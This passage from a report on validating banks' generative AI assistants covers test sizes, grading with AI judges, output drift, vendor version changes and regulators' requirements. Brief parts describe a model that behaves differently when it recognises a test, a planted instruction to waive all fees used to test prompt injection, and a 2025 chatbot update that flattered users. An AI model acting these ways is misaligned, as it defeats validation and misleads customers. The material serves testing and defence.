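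Testing a model on real questions can still give misleading results if the questions are filtered first. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested financial AI on 230 requests chosen from more than 38,000 real ones. They removed duplicates, off-topic requests and anything unclear, which makes sense for comparing products, but they note that the sample is not representative. A bank that filtered its test questions the same way would remove many of those its assistant is most likely to get wrong.

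In October 2025 the HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* described how ten Hong Kong banks tested 15 uses of generative AI in its sandbox. The banks tried ordinary, follow-up, misspelled and confused questions, such as a request to apply for another bank's credit card. One bank tested a chatbot for bias by sending it pairs of questions that were identical except for one personal detail. It then hid those details in the replies and compared more than 500 results for similarity, clarity and tone. This test works on free text, so it fills part of the gap that Singapore's Veritas calculation left.

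Rare but serious cases need their own sample. If 1% of chats are fraud reports, a random sample of 3,000 chats will include only about 30 of them, too few to estimate their failure rate reliably. The bank should collect several hundred fraud reports, test the handover on them, and report the result separately, because adding hundreds of hard cases to the random sample would distort the overall failure rate.

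The cases must also be independent of one another. Suppose a tester takes 300 questions and writes ten versions of each. If the price list has the wrong fee for foreign payments, all ten versions of the Tokyo question will fail, and if it has the right fee, they will probably all pass. The 3,000 cases then provide little more evidence than the original 300 would.

### How many clean answers are enough

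Suppose the assistant gives a bad answer with probability p. The chance that n independent questions all get good answers is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence, the largest failure rate consistent with such a clean test is the p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

A bank that tests 300 answers and finds no failures can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 answers with no failures, that it is probably below 0.1%.

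| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails | Bad answers a year at that rate, in a million chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 100 |

A large retail bank could plausibly handle a million chats a year, so an assistant that makes no errors on 3,000 test questions might still give 1,000 customers a bad answer every year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure, since failing to act on 1,000 fraud reports would be far more serious than needlessly refusing 1,000 requests.

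Requiring zero failures can also reject a good assistant. An assistant that fails once in 2,000 chats has half the failure rate that the 0.1% standard allows, but only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a failure. The bank could instead allow up to three failures in 7,750 questions. This would still rule out a 0.1% failure rate and raise the good assistant's chance of passing to 46%, but graders would have more than twice as much to read.

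The bank must fix the number of questions and the pass mark in advance. If the assistant's true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, it has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-question test by luck. If the project team makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again with new questions, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Validators should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

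### Who grades the answers

Grading 3,000 answers at three minutes each takes one person 150 hours, or about four weeks. Experts also disagree. Zhou and colleagues had two senior financial experts judge each item separately, with a third to settle disputes, and the experts agreed about 90% of the time on whether a financial claim was true. Checking a fee against a price list is easier, but if a bank is trying to measure a failure rate of 0.1%, careless mistakes in even 1% of the grades would outnumber the real failures. The bank needs a written answer key and a second reader for every reply that the first reader marks as wrong.

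Automatic grading is cheaper. The simplest kind compares the reply with a stored answer, but it can mark a correct reply wrong if the two are written differently. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that on one set of questions about company accounts, between 58% and 61% of the answers it graded as correct gave a percentage where the answer key had a decimal. An exact-match program would have marked more than half of the correct answers wrong.

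Some banks in Hong Kong's sandbox used scores that measure how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer. One bank, drafting reports of suspicious transactions, raised its scores from below 0.02 to above 0.86 by training a model further on 1,000 examples. The higher scores are good evidence that the drafts had come to resemble the experts' reports, but little evidence that the amounts were right. If the correct reply is "The fee for card payments abroad is 3% of the amount" and a model writes 2%, ten of the eleven words still match.

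The more flexible option is to have another language model grade the reply against written criteria. The HKMA calls this "LLM as a judge" and explains how to set it up by defining each criterion, writing instructions that ask for a score from 1 to 5 with a reason, and looking for patterns in the results. It also lists the hallucination rate among the measures for chatbots. But it doesn't report any bank's hallucination rate or how often the AI judges were wrong, and it sets no rule for the number of test cases. The HKMA encourages all banks to use these lessons, which describe the method well but give validators in Hong Kong no standard for judging the results.

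### How good AI graders are

Two 2026 studies measured AI graders on financial text. In one, by Zhou and colleagues, an AI auditor broke an assistant's replies into separate claims and checked whether the assistant's records supported each claim and whether it was true. The auditor agreed with experts about 92% of the time on each question, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

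A grader can have high overall agreement and still miss many bad answers, and the number it misses is what matters to a bank. Cho and colleagues measured this directly. They took 404 sound replies from simulated Korean banking conversations and made a matching set with an error in each, often by changing a number or a single term. Then they asked various models to find the errors. In the table, the false-alarm rate is calculated from their published figures, and the last two columns apply both rates to 10,000 chats of which 100 are bad.

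| Grader | Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Bad answers found, of 100 | Good answers flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 11% | 78 | about 1,080 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 8% | 80 | about 760 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 11% | 84 | about 1,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 88% | 96 | about 8,750 |

Llama catches the most errors only because it flags nearly every reply. With the other three models, staff would have to read around ten or more flagged replies to find one real mistake. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the errors were deliberately subtle, so a current model grading an ordinary bank's chats should do better.

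The graders were weakest on refusals. The strongest models often marked a refusal as a fault even when it was right because the documents did not contain the answer. This matters for the fee assistant because a cautious bank will instruct it to say when it can't find a fee. A small model that Cho and colleagues trained on examples of these errors outperformed all the larger ones overall, so a bank may do better to train a grader on its own mistakes than to buy the most powerful model available.

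### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose the bank's grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If it flags 300 of 10,000 chats, or 3%, the true failure rate is about 1.3%.

If x of the 10,000 answers are bad, the grader flags 0.8x of them. It also flags 2% of the remaining 10,000 − x. The two must add up to 300, which makes x about 128, so the true failure rate is about 1.3%. Of the 300 flagged replies, about 197 are fine, and the grader has missed 26 bad ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula, which dates from 1978 and which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. In the terms used here:

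true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If an LLM grader flags 3% of answers, catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, the corrected share of bad answers is (3% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or 1.3%. The raw 3% is too high because good answers far outnumber bad ones, so a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. If more than about 9% of answers were bad, the same grader would undercount them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected figure with a confidence interval instead of the raw score.

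The interval can be wide because the bank has to estimate its grader's false-alarm rate by having people grade some of the same replies. If they check 500 good replies and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, the estimate is 2%, but the real rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. With those figures, the formula puts the assistant's failure rate between zero and 2.4%, a range too wide to help the bank decide whether to launch. Checking 5,000 good replies narrows it to between 0.7% and 1.7%, so people have to do a great deal of grading before the automatic grader saves labour.

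A weak grader makes this worse, because the formula divides by the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The gap is 78 points in the example but only about 7 for Llama in the Korean test, where a one-point error in the false-alarm rate would move the estimate by about 14 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the distortion can be severe when evaluators measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to several models. A bank should remeasure these rates for each language and each major version of the assistant.

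A bank deciding whether to launch can get round the problem more simply by having staff read every reply that the grader flags and discard the false alarms. If none of the flags in 3,000 cases is real, the bank still has to allow for the 20% of failures that the grader misses, so it can rule out only failure rates above 0.125%, rather than above 0.1%. Testing 3,750 cases would lower that limit to 0.1%, and staff would have to read only about 75 flagged replies.

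### How often financial assistants get things wrong

Published evidence suggests that many assistants would fail a 0.1% standard by a wide margin. Cho and colleagues report a field test of the chatbot most like the fee assistant, which an unnamed financial service used and which also answered from retrieved documents. Assessors read 2,265 of its replies and marked 960 as faulty. Experts then examined 434 of the faulty replies and found hallucinations in 224. If the other faulty replies were similar, about 22% of all replies contained a hallucination. The most common types of hallucination were invented details and answers to questions that the documents didn't cover.

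That estimate assumes the 434 were typical, and the test was a pilot of one system. The broader category is arguably more relevant to a bank because it included replies based on outdated documents, and a wrong fee misleads a customer whether the model invented it or took it from last year's price list.

Error rates were lower in the laboratory. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant passages and had each answer 404 questions. Only 35 of the 808 answers, about 4%, contradicted the passages, added unsupported claims or missed the point. In the field test, about 14% of replies had these kinds of error. The models and graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but a bank should expect its assistant to perform better in a controlled test than in use.

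Zhou and colleagues compared 18 combinations of a model and the software that handles its searches, tools and instructions. The share of replies with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9% to 47.0%. Their tasks included investment research, which is much harder than explaining a fee, but even on the simplest questions, an average of 12% of replies contained a hallucination. That average is imprecise because there were only ten such questions.

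Long replies contain many claims, so they are more likely to include an error even when the error rate per claim is low. The highest error rate was 2.38% of claims. At that rate, a short reply with three claims would include at least one false claim about 7% of the time, if errors were independent.

The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 71 and 89 out of 100 for quality, depending on which of four programs ran it. A bank therefore can't rely on a vendor's tests of the model alone, and has to test the finished assistant with the bank's own instructions and documents.

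The results also depend on how the test defines a hallucination. Zhou and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false and the assistant's records don't support it. They put errors copied from a source in another category, although these can still lower the quality score. By that definition, an outdated fee copied from an old price list is not a hallucination, so a bank that set a limit on hallucinations alone could miss one of its most likely failures.

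### Identical questions, different answers

A scorecard gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a language model's answers can vary, depending partly on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely next fragment of text, and the HKMA's sandbox report describes such a model as "highly deterministic".

Measurements are less reassuring. Two IBM researchers, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models identical financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions, 480 runs in all. One task was to answer questions from the annual reports of three large US banks. At temperature zero, the share of identical answers on that task varied enormously:

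| Model | Identical answers at temperature 0 | At temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work, but their evidence is thin. The five models they tested differ in many ways besides size, and one of the two with perfect scores is IBM's own. With only 16 runs, a perfect score is also consistent with a true rate as low as about 81%. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found variation in a small model too. At temperature zero, repeating the same request gave distinct outputs in about 9% of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 24% with GPT-4o mini.

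Khatchadourian and Franco themselves cite research by the company Thinking Machines Lab that points to a different cause. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the calculation. In one test, a large model produced 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The company got identical answers by re-engineering the software, which suggests that the variation isn't an unavoidable result of model size. But a bank that rents a model can't control how its vendor batches requests.

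Most of this variation is harmless. The IBM test counted two answers as different if a single character changed, and many of the differing answers may have stated the same facts. A validator needs to know whether the fee changes. If the assistant misquotes the Tokyo fee one time in ten, asking once will probably miss the fault, but asking 16 times has an 81% chance of revealing it. Repeating the most important questions makes sense, although the repeats don't count as extra independent cases when the bank calculates its failure rate.

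### What a bank can reproduce

The IBM measurements support ASIFMA's objection that firms can't realistically reproduce an AI system's results, at least for the exact wording of replies. ASIFMA also asked MAS for broader language that covers errors and drift in generative models.

ASIFMA's alternative, a process that an auditor can follow, is necessary, but a validator can ask for more because several things about the fee assistant are reproducible.

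With a full audit log, a bank's staff can reconstruct exactly what the model received. Khatchadourian and Franco kept such a record for their tests, including the version of each document, so that someone could replay a case months later. They also fixed the order in which the software supplied passages to the model, since a different order can change the answer. A replay may produce different words, but it will show whether the model had the right documents, such as the correct price list.

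Validators can also reproduce the failure rate. If the assistant answers 94% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points in either direction on a different 500, so a second validator who gets 92% has reproduced the finding.

The grading should also be reproducible. Zhou and colleagues repeated their whole evaluation three times on the same 100 questions, and the average quality score typically varied by about a quarter of a point out of 100. That is a useful target for a bank, because it can't reliably compare two versions of the assistant if its graders give very different marks to the same replies.

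Finally, the bank can make the most important fact in the reply reproducible by having ordinary software fill it in. One bank in the Hong Kong sandbox found that details such as product names confused its model, so it trained the model to write placeholders, which software then filled in from a live database. A bank could do the same with fees. The wording around the fee might vary, but the figure would always match the database, and a validator could check that part with conventional software tests. The bank would still need to test whether the model chooses the right placeholder.

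### Whether the model can recognise a test

Testing relies on the model behaving the same way in service as in the test. Recent models' outputs sometimes include text, in the middle of a task, suggesting that the model is being tested, so its behavior in service may differ.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is a serious problem for anyone testing for misbehavior. It matters much less for an assistant that answers questions about fees. A real customer's question about a card charge looks the same in a test as in service, and most wrong fees come from bad retrieval or fabrication, which don't depend on whether the model detects a test. The problem matters more when the bank tests conduct, such as whether an agent that can issue refunds stays within its limits. Those tests should use real case formats and the live system's instructions, with no obvious test names or dummy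 accounts.

The bank can also check for the problem without knowing whether the model can distinguish tests from real use. If the assistant fails none of 3,000 test questions but then gives bad answers to 1% of real customers, the test did not match real use, whatever the reason.

### Monitoring after launch

A million chats a year is about 19,000 a week. If people read a random 200 of them each week and the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, perhaps because someone uploaded an old price list, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first week. With a sample of 50, the chance would be only 39%. One failure is a good reason to read more chats on the same subject, but it isn't proof of a problem, because at the normal rate a sample of 200 would include at least one failure in roughly one week in five.

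An automatic grader can read all 19,000 chats. The number it flags is a poor measure of the failure rate, for the reasons above, but a good way to detect change, because the number of false alarms stays roughly constant. The grader in the example would flag about 400 chats a week at a failure rate of 0.1% and about 535 at 1%. Chance rarely moves the weekly count by more than 40, so the rise would be obvious.

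Several Hong Kong banks set up regular re-evaluation of this kind and added user feedback. Complaints are useful, but they arrive late and don't cover every error. A customer who is wrongly told that a payment in Tokyo has no fee will complain when the statement comes, but one who isn't told about a refund they are owed may never complain.

The grader itself can drift, particularly if it also runs on a vendor's model. The bank should keep a few hundred replies that people have already marked, run them through the grader every month, and investigate if it starts flagging different ones.

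## Can a bank validate a model that a vendor hosts and can change?

A bank's test results apply only to the version it tested. If the vendor behind the fee assistant replaces the model in March, the answers the bank graded in January are weak evidence about the replies customers will get in April. The bank can still validate such a model if it can keep one version running while it tests the next. Whether it can do so depends more on the contract than on what the vendor publishes about how it built the model.

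### What validators need and what vendors provide

Validators can open the files of a scorecard the bank built itself, but for a hosted model they rely on what the vendor publishes, usually a report at each release (often called a model card or system card), technical documentation for developers and a list of retirement dates.

| What a validator needs | What large vendors typically provide | What the bank still lacks |
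|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad types of source, often a cut-off date | Whether the data included old copies of the bank's own price list |
| Design choices | A general description; size and training method are often secret | Grounds for judging conceptual soundness |
| Test results | Scores on public benchmarks and safety tests | Any result on this bank's fees and customers |
| Version history | Dated version names, release notes, retirement dates | A list of the changes in behaviour that matter to the bank |
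| Changes to servers and software | Sometimes a report after a fault | Notice beforehand |

OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. Disclosure has not clearly improved since. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a Stanford-led team of academic researchers, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly added companies, but training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

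How much this matters depends on the use. The fee assistant should take its answers from the bank's price list, so a validator can do without a full account of the training data. It matters more for a tool that summarises loan applications, because a bias from training could affect who gets a loan and the bank would have no document to check it against.

Banks can get slightly more information about vendors' models because of European law. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. A bank in Singapore or Dubai can read the summary and ask for a contract that includes the documentation the vendor must already prepare for European customers.

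Vendors do better on version history. They commonly offer a model under two kinds of name. A general name points to whichever version the vendor currently recommends, so the model can change without any action by the bank. A dated name points to one version until the vendor retires it. A bank should use the dated name so that its validation still applies to the model it is running, and a validator can quickly check this in the assistant's settings.

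Vendors eventually retire even dated versions of their models. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If a bank buys the same model through a cloud company, that company can set its own retirement dates, so the dates that apply are those of the company named in the bank's contract.

### Compensatory testing

Under paragraph 4.11 of MAS's draft guidelines, a firm would do *compensatory testing* if a vendor's disclosures were inadequate, meaning extra tests to make up for the missing information. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* lists the other controls in the draft. A firm would test the AI in its own setting with its own data, consider how dependent it is on one supplier, assess the supply chain and plan for a failure. It would also update its contracts to include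 audit rights and require notice when a supplier introduces AI.

MAS did not prescribe particular tests. For the fee assistant, a validator could start from each gap in the vendor's documents and design a test for it:

- The vendor publishes no results in Tamil, so the bank grades replies to Tamil questions itself.
- The vendor doesn't disclose whether the training data included the bank's website. The validator asks about the Tokyo charge with the retrieval software switched off. If the model quotes a fee from memory, a retrieval fault in service could produce a confident wrong answer where the bank wanted a refusal.
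- The vendor reports little about how the model treats instructions hidden in documents. The validator puts a sentence in a test copy of the price list telling the assistant to waive all fees, and checks whether it obeys.
- The vendor gives no figures on very long conversations, so the bank tests whether the assistant still hands over a fraud report after 40 messages.

With 300 cases for each gap and three minutes to grade a reply, this takes 60 hours. That is reasonable once but harder to justify for every use of the same model, so a bank with 60 uses should run the general tests once and repeat only those that depend on the use.

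Testing the model's replies can't show a bank whether the vendor keeps customers' messages or trains on them, and it can't rule out odd behaviour that only a rare input would trigger. The bank needs promises in the contract to cover these gaps, and the audit rights in MAS's draft would give it some means of checking those promises.

A bank that tests the model with real complaints discloses customer information to the vendor, and section 47 of Singapore's Banking Act protects that information. The bank can remove names and card numbers first and leave the rest of each complaint as the customer wrote it.

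### What each supervisor asks about vendors

The table compares the parts of each regime that deal with outside models.

| Supervisor | Information from the vendor | Testing by the bank | Changes and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS (2025 draft) | Supply chain assessment, audit rights | With its own data, plus compensatory testing | Notice when a supplier adds AI; contingency plan |
| Hong Kong's SFC | Whether the supplier has sound model risk controls | Validation and end-to-end testing if the firm customises the model | Continued monitoring; contingency plan |
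| US agencies (conventional models only) | An understanding of design, data and performance | Validation by staff or outsiders | Monitoring of results |
| UAE central bank | Audit and information rights, yearly cybersecurity reviews | Same standards as for in-house models | Tests of automatic updates before they go live |
| Japan's FSA (largest banks) | Whatever the vendor will share | Validation on that basis | Contingency plan |

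Dubai's DFSA, by Waystone's account, asks for effective oversight of outside providers and leaves the method to firms.

The SFC's approach is the most useful when a vendor keeps its model secret. The SFC wants brokers to choose suppliers carefully and examine how those suppliers control their own models. A vendor that won't reveal its training data may be willing to explain who approves a new version, what tests it must pass and how quickly the vendor can withdraw it. Those answers would help the bank judge whether the fee assistant will work next month.

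The American text is less clear on this point. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies describe sound practice as understanding the vendor model's "conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance", although they accept that a vendor may keep much of this secret. This most likely means that the bank should learn what it can and rely on monitoring for the rest. The agencies also say that a bank should document, justify and evaluate any changes it makes to adapt a vendor's model to its needs. For the fee assistant, that would cover the parts the bank controls, which are the standing instructions, the retrieval software and the price list. But the 2026 text does not cover generative AI, so a US bank would be applying the idea voluntarily.

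In Singapore, the vendor may also fall under MAS's proposed general guidelines on third-party risk. These would scale a firm's effort to its size and complexity and to the risk and materiality of the service, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS seeks feedback on proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management*. The fee assistant's vendor is both a third party and a supplier of AI, so the bank could face two assessments of one contract.

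### The industry's objections

ASIFMA raised the problem of duplicate vendor assessments in its January 2026 letter to MAS. Banks already assess suppliers on what would happen if the whole arrangement failed. The draft's test of AI risk was based on the characteristics of the model or system, and ASIFMA thought the two tests would run in parallel with no clear link. The simplest solution is one supplier file with a section on AI. A bank needs both tests, because a vendor outage and a wrong fee are different failures, but it doesn't need two departments to send the vendor separate questionnaires.

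ASIFMA's larger objection was to covering AI that suppliers use in their own work, in addition to AI that the firm buys. It argued that nearly every supplier will soon use AI somewhere, and that controls such as oversight of the model itself make little sense for a tool the bank did not choose or configure.

If 1,600 of a bank's 2,000 suppliers use some AI, assessing them at one day each would take one person more than seven years. But it would be better to choose which suppliers to assess by whether their AI can affect what customers are told or what the bank decides, rather than by whether the bank is buying AI from them. The bank has no reason to assess a courier that plans its routes with AI. If a translation agency uses AI to put the price list into Tamil, however, any mistake goes straight into the documents that the fee assistant reads, even though the bank only bought a translation.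 The bank could use a short form to ask all 1,600 suppliers whether their AI can have such effects, then assess the hundred or so that answer yes.

MAS kept the wider scope. CNA reports that the final guidelines hold firms accountable for AI that third parties operate, but only in services the firms deliver. This covers the translation agency but leaves some room to treat the courier more lightly. MAS also wants firms to apply the guidelines in proportion to risk, which gives them further room to do so.

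ASIFMA also wanted vendors to be responsible for what they control. It suggested dividing responsibility according to how the firm receives the AI, for instance whether the model runs on the firm's own computers or the vendor supplies a finished online service. Vendors would support their share with attestations and certifications. ASIFMA said similar ideas had come up in MAS's own Veritas project and the EU's AI Act.

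MAS says firms stay accountable. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the draft, had already reached the same conclusion and applied it to open-source models as well as vendors' products. This is the better rule for a supervisor because MAS licenses the bank and can inspect and penalise it, but may have no authority over an AI developer in California. The bank is also the one that decides to put the model in front of customers.

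ASIFMA's point still applies between the bank and the vendor. The bank is at fault if the assistant quotes an old fee because nobody removed last year's price list, but if the vendor changes a dated model version without notice, the vendor is at fault and the contract should make it pay at least some of the cost. Large vendors tend to cap their liability, and a small bank has little power to change their standard terms. A certificate helps less than ASIFMA implies, since it usually shows that the vendor follows its own procedures, not whether the assistant can read this bank's price list.

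ASIFMA also asked MAS how it defined "inadequate" disclosure, and how the term would apply to commercial and open-source models. The question is fair, because every hosted language model's disclosure is inadequate compared with what a bank knows about its own scorecards, and by that standard the term would not distinguish one model from another. A bank could instead judge disclosure by use, and treat it as inadequate when the vendor leaves open a question whose answer could change the bank's decision to launch. By that test, a vendor's silence about Tamil matters for the fee assistant but not for a tool that sorts English-language IT requests.

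The association's members also worried about frequent changes that vendors make without notice. They proposed that the duty to secure notice should cover general-purpose AI providers with whom the firm has a direct contract. That would include the fee assistant's vendor but not a call-centre software company that adds an AI summary of each complaint, a change the bank would want to know about if staff began to rely on the summaries. ASIFMA also asked whether "introduced" covers background tools such as copilots. Asking about effects on customers and decisions would settle most of those cases as well.

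The draft included controls on third-party AI in its life-cycle expectations, and MAS has given firms until 7 October 2028 to meet the final version of those expectations. Banks should fix their contracts before then, because a multi-year agreement signed in 2026 without notice or audit rights could still be in force on that date.

### How hosted models have changed

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems Anthropic uses to run its Claude models made some replies worse. One fault sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, affecting under 1% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Anthropic later said that its own evaluations had not picked up the problems users were reporting. No new model version caused these faults, so specifying a fixed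 version by name would not have protected a bank.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Standard tests and trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. A bank's fee assistant with the same fault might agree with an angry customer that a valid charge was unfair, and a validator who tested only polite questions would not find the fault.

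In an older study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Over the same period, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, improved on that task, and GPT-4 got better at questions that combine several facts. The share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around it.

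These models are long out of date, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. The formatting result is still the most useful for a bank. A programmer could delete the extra marks in seconds, but software that expected plain code would have failed. The same kind of failure could happen if the fee assistant writes a placeholder that ordinary software replaces with the current fee. A new version that spells the placeholder slightly differently could leave customers looking at a blank or a code where the fee should be, even if it scores better on every benchmark the vendor publishes.

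A bank can detect unannounced changes by asking the live assistant the same few hundred questions every week, even when the version name hasn't changed. Software can check most of the answers against stored fees, so this takes little staff time.

### A version change in the fee assistant

Suppose the vendor tells the bank that the model version behind its assistant will stop working in 90 days and recommends the successor. Since launch, the bank has tested the assistant on 1,000 questions with agreed answers.

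The customer-service department, which owns the assistant, first asks the old version all 1,000 questions twice. Some answers will switch between right and wrong by chance, and staff need to know how many before they attribute any change to the new version. They then ask the new version the same questions and compare the answers question by question.

Suppose the old version answers 960 of the 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 951. Because both versions answered the same questions, staff can look only at those where the result changed. Suppose the new version gets 12 questions wrong that the old one got right, and three right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 15 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance that 12 or more would be for the worse is then 576 in 32,768, or just under 2%, so the new version is probably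 worse at something. If the versions had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions, a difference of nine would mean little, because chance alone could produce a gap of nearly two percentage points.

The 12 failed questions may show what the problem is. If eight of them concern cards with a monthly allowance of free foreign payments, staff can reword the instructions about allowances and test again. They need new allowance questions for the retest, because an instruction written to fix eight known failures will probably fix those eight whether or not it helps other customers.

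Not every change deserves this much work. A bank might set the rules in advance, roughly like this:

| Change | What the bank retests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New price list | Fee questions, with the answer key updated | The owner |
| Reworded standing instructions | All 1,000 questions, fraud handover, loan questions | The owner, after telling the validators |
| Successor version from the same vendor | The same, in every language, plus placeholders and angry customers | The validators |
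| Model from another vendor | Everything, including the contract and data protection | The risk committee, on the validators' advice |
| Unexplained drop in the weekly check | All 1,000 questions at once | The owner can suspend; only the validators can restore |

The last row gives the power to stop the assistant and the power to restart it to different people. The owner sees problems first and should not need permission to withdraw the assistant, but also has the most to gain from bringing it back early.

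Moving to a new version of a vendor's model could take a bank nine weeks. If comparing the versions takes one week, rewording and rechecking the instructions two, the validators' own tests two, and their decision one, the bank will have used six weeks. It would then be sensible to send 5% of customers to the new version for two weeks while staff read those replies, and to move everyone in the ninth week. The total of 63 days fits within 90 days' notice but not within 60, even if nothing goes wrong. A bank that can't get more than 60 days' notice will have to begin testing each new version when the vendor releases it, without waiting for the retirement notice.

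Staying on a dated version until shortly before the vendor retires it lets the bank revalidate less often, but the old version may lack the new one's protection against some attacks. If the security problem is serious, the bank would be right to move early and have staff approve each reply until the validators finish.

If the new version fails, the bank can return to the old one while it still runs. After that, it could switch to another vendor's model, but only one it has already tested, which means paying for two sets of tests. The last resort is a menu of fixed answers backed by the call centre. If customers ask 4,000 questions a day and the menu handles 80%, staff must answer the other 800. At four minutes each, that takes 53 hours a day, or about eight people. If the bank has moved those people to other work, this fallback won't work, even if it is in the bank's plan.

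ASIFMA asked MAS when it expects a true "kill switch" and when a lesser control would do, such as sending requests to a different system or switching off one function. For the fee assistant, the lesser controls are often better. If only its answers on allowances are wrong, the bank can send those questions to staff and leave the rest running.

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to run, avoids much of the problem. The bank can keep a copy on its own computers, where nobody else can change or retire it. The bank still won't know much about the training data, and it must pay for servers, security and specialist staff. That could be a reasonable trade for a large bank with a stable, narrow task like explaining fees. Small banks would probably have to pay another company to host the model, which brings back some of the dependence, though the contract can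 require the host not to change the copy.

### Reliance on a few vendors

MAS's draft and the SFC's circular both ask firms to consider how much they depend on particular suppliers. Within one bank, dozens of uses may share one model, so the fee assistant, the complaint-drafting tool and the software that reads loan documents could all get worse on the same day. The bank can use its AI inventory to find every affected use.

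Adding a second vendor protects a bank against outages only if the two vendors are separate. Suppose each vendor's service is down 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If the failures were independent, both would be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each vendor's downtime came from a cloud company they both use, they would be down together for more than four hours. This is a realistic concern in Dubai's financial centre, where firms rely heavily on the same three cloud companies.

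If many banks use the same vendor's model, one fault could reach customers of all of them at once. No bank can measure this risk, because none knows what its competitors use. ASIFMA's *Response to MAS Consultation Paper on Proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that the industry increasingly relies on outside providers, but an industry letter can't show how many banks depend on the same one. A supervisor could find out by collecting from each bank's AI inventory the vendor, version and host for every important use.

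### Should supervisors examine vendors directly?

If 50 banks in Hong Kong use one vendor, their validators will send it much the same questions, and it will probably send them all the same standard reply. A supervisor with power over the vendor could ask once and demand a proper answer.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets EU financial authorities oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to cooperate, for up to six months. They can only recommend improvements, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the recommendations. In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, which included the cloud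 businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company whose main business is developing language models.

The United Kingdom has had similar rules since January 2025 for suppliers that the Treasury designates. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal agencies examine some companies that perform services for banks. Congress had tasks such as bookkeeping and cheque processing in mind, so whether the Act covers a hosted language model is arguable.

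Asian and Gulf supervisors mostly oversee vendors through the banks. MAS, for example, expects contracts for important outsourced services to let MAS itself inspect the supplier. That right is useful with a local data centre, but much less so with an AI developer abroad that has thousands of business customers, few of them in Singapore.

Direct oversight of vendors would add most in areas that banks can see little of. An examiner could check how a vendor approves changes to its servers, whether it keeps its promises about customer data, and how long it takes to tell customers about a fault like Anthropic's in 2025. But the EU and UK regimes are about resilience, meaning whether services keep running and recover from attacks, so an examiner working under them would have little reason to check whether a new version of a model reads price lists worse than the old one.

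If supervisors examine vendors directly, banks might treat a supervised vendor as an approved one and test less. Supervisors also compete with AI companies for the few people who could examine such a vendor well, and a developer could reasonably object to separate inspections by 20 national supervisors. Joint examinations would help with both the staffing and the repetition, but supervisors would need agreements on sharing confidential findings.

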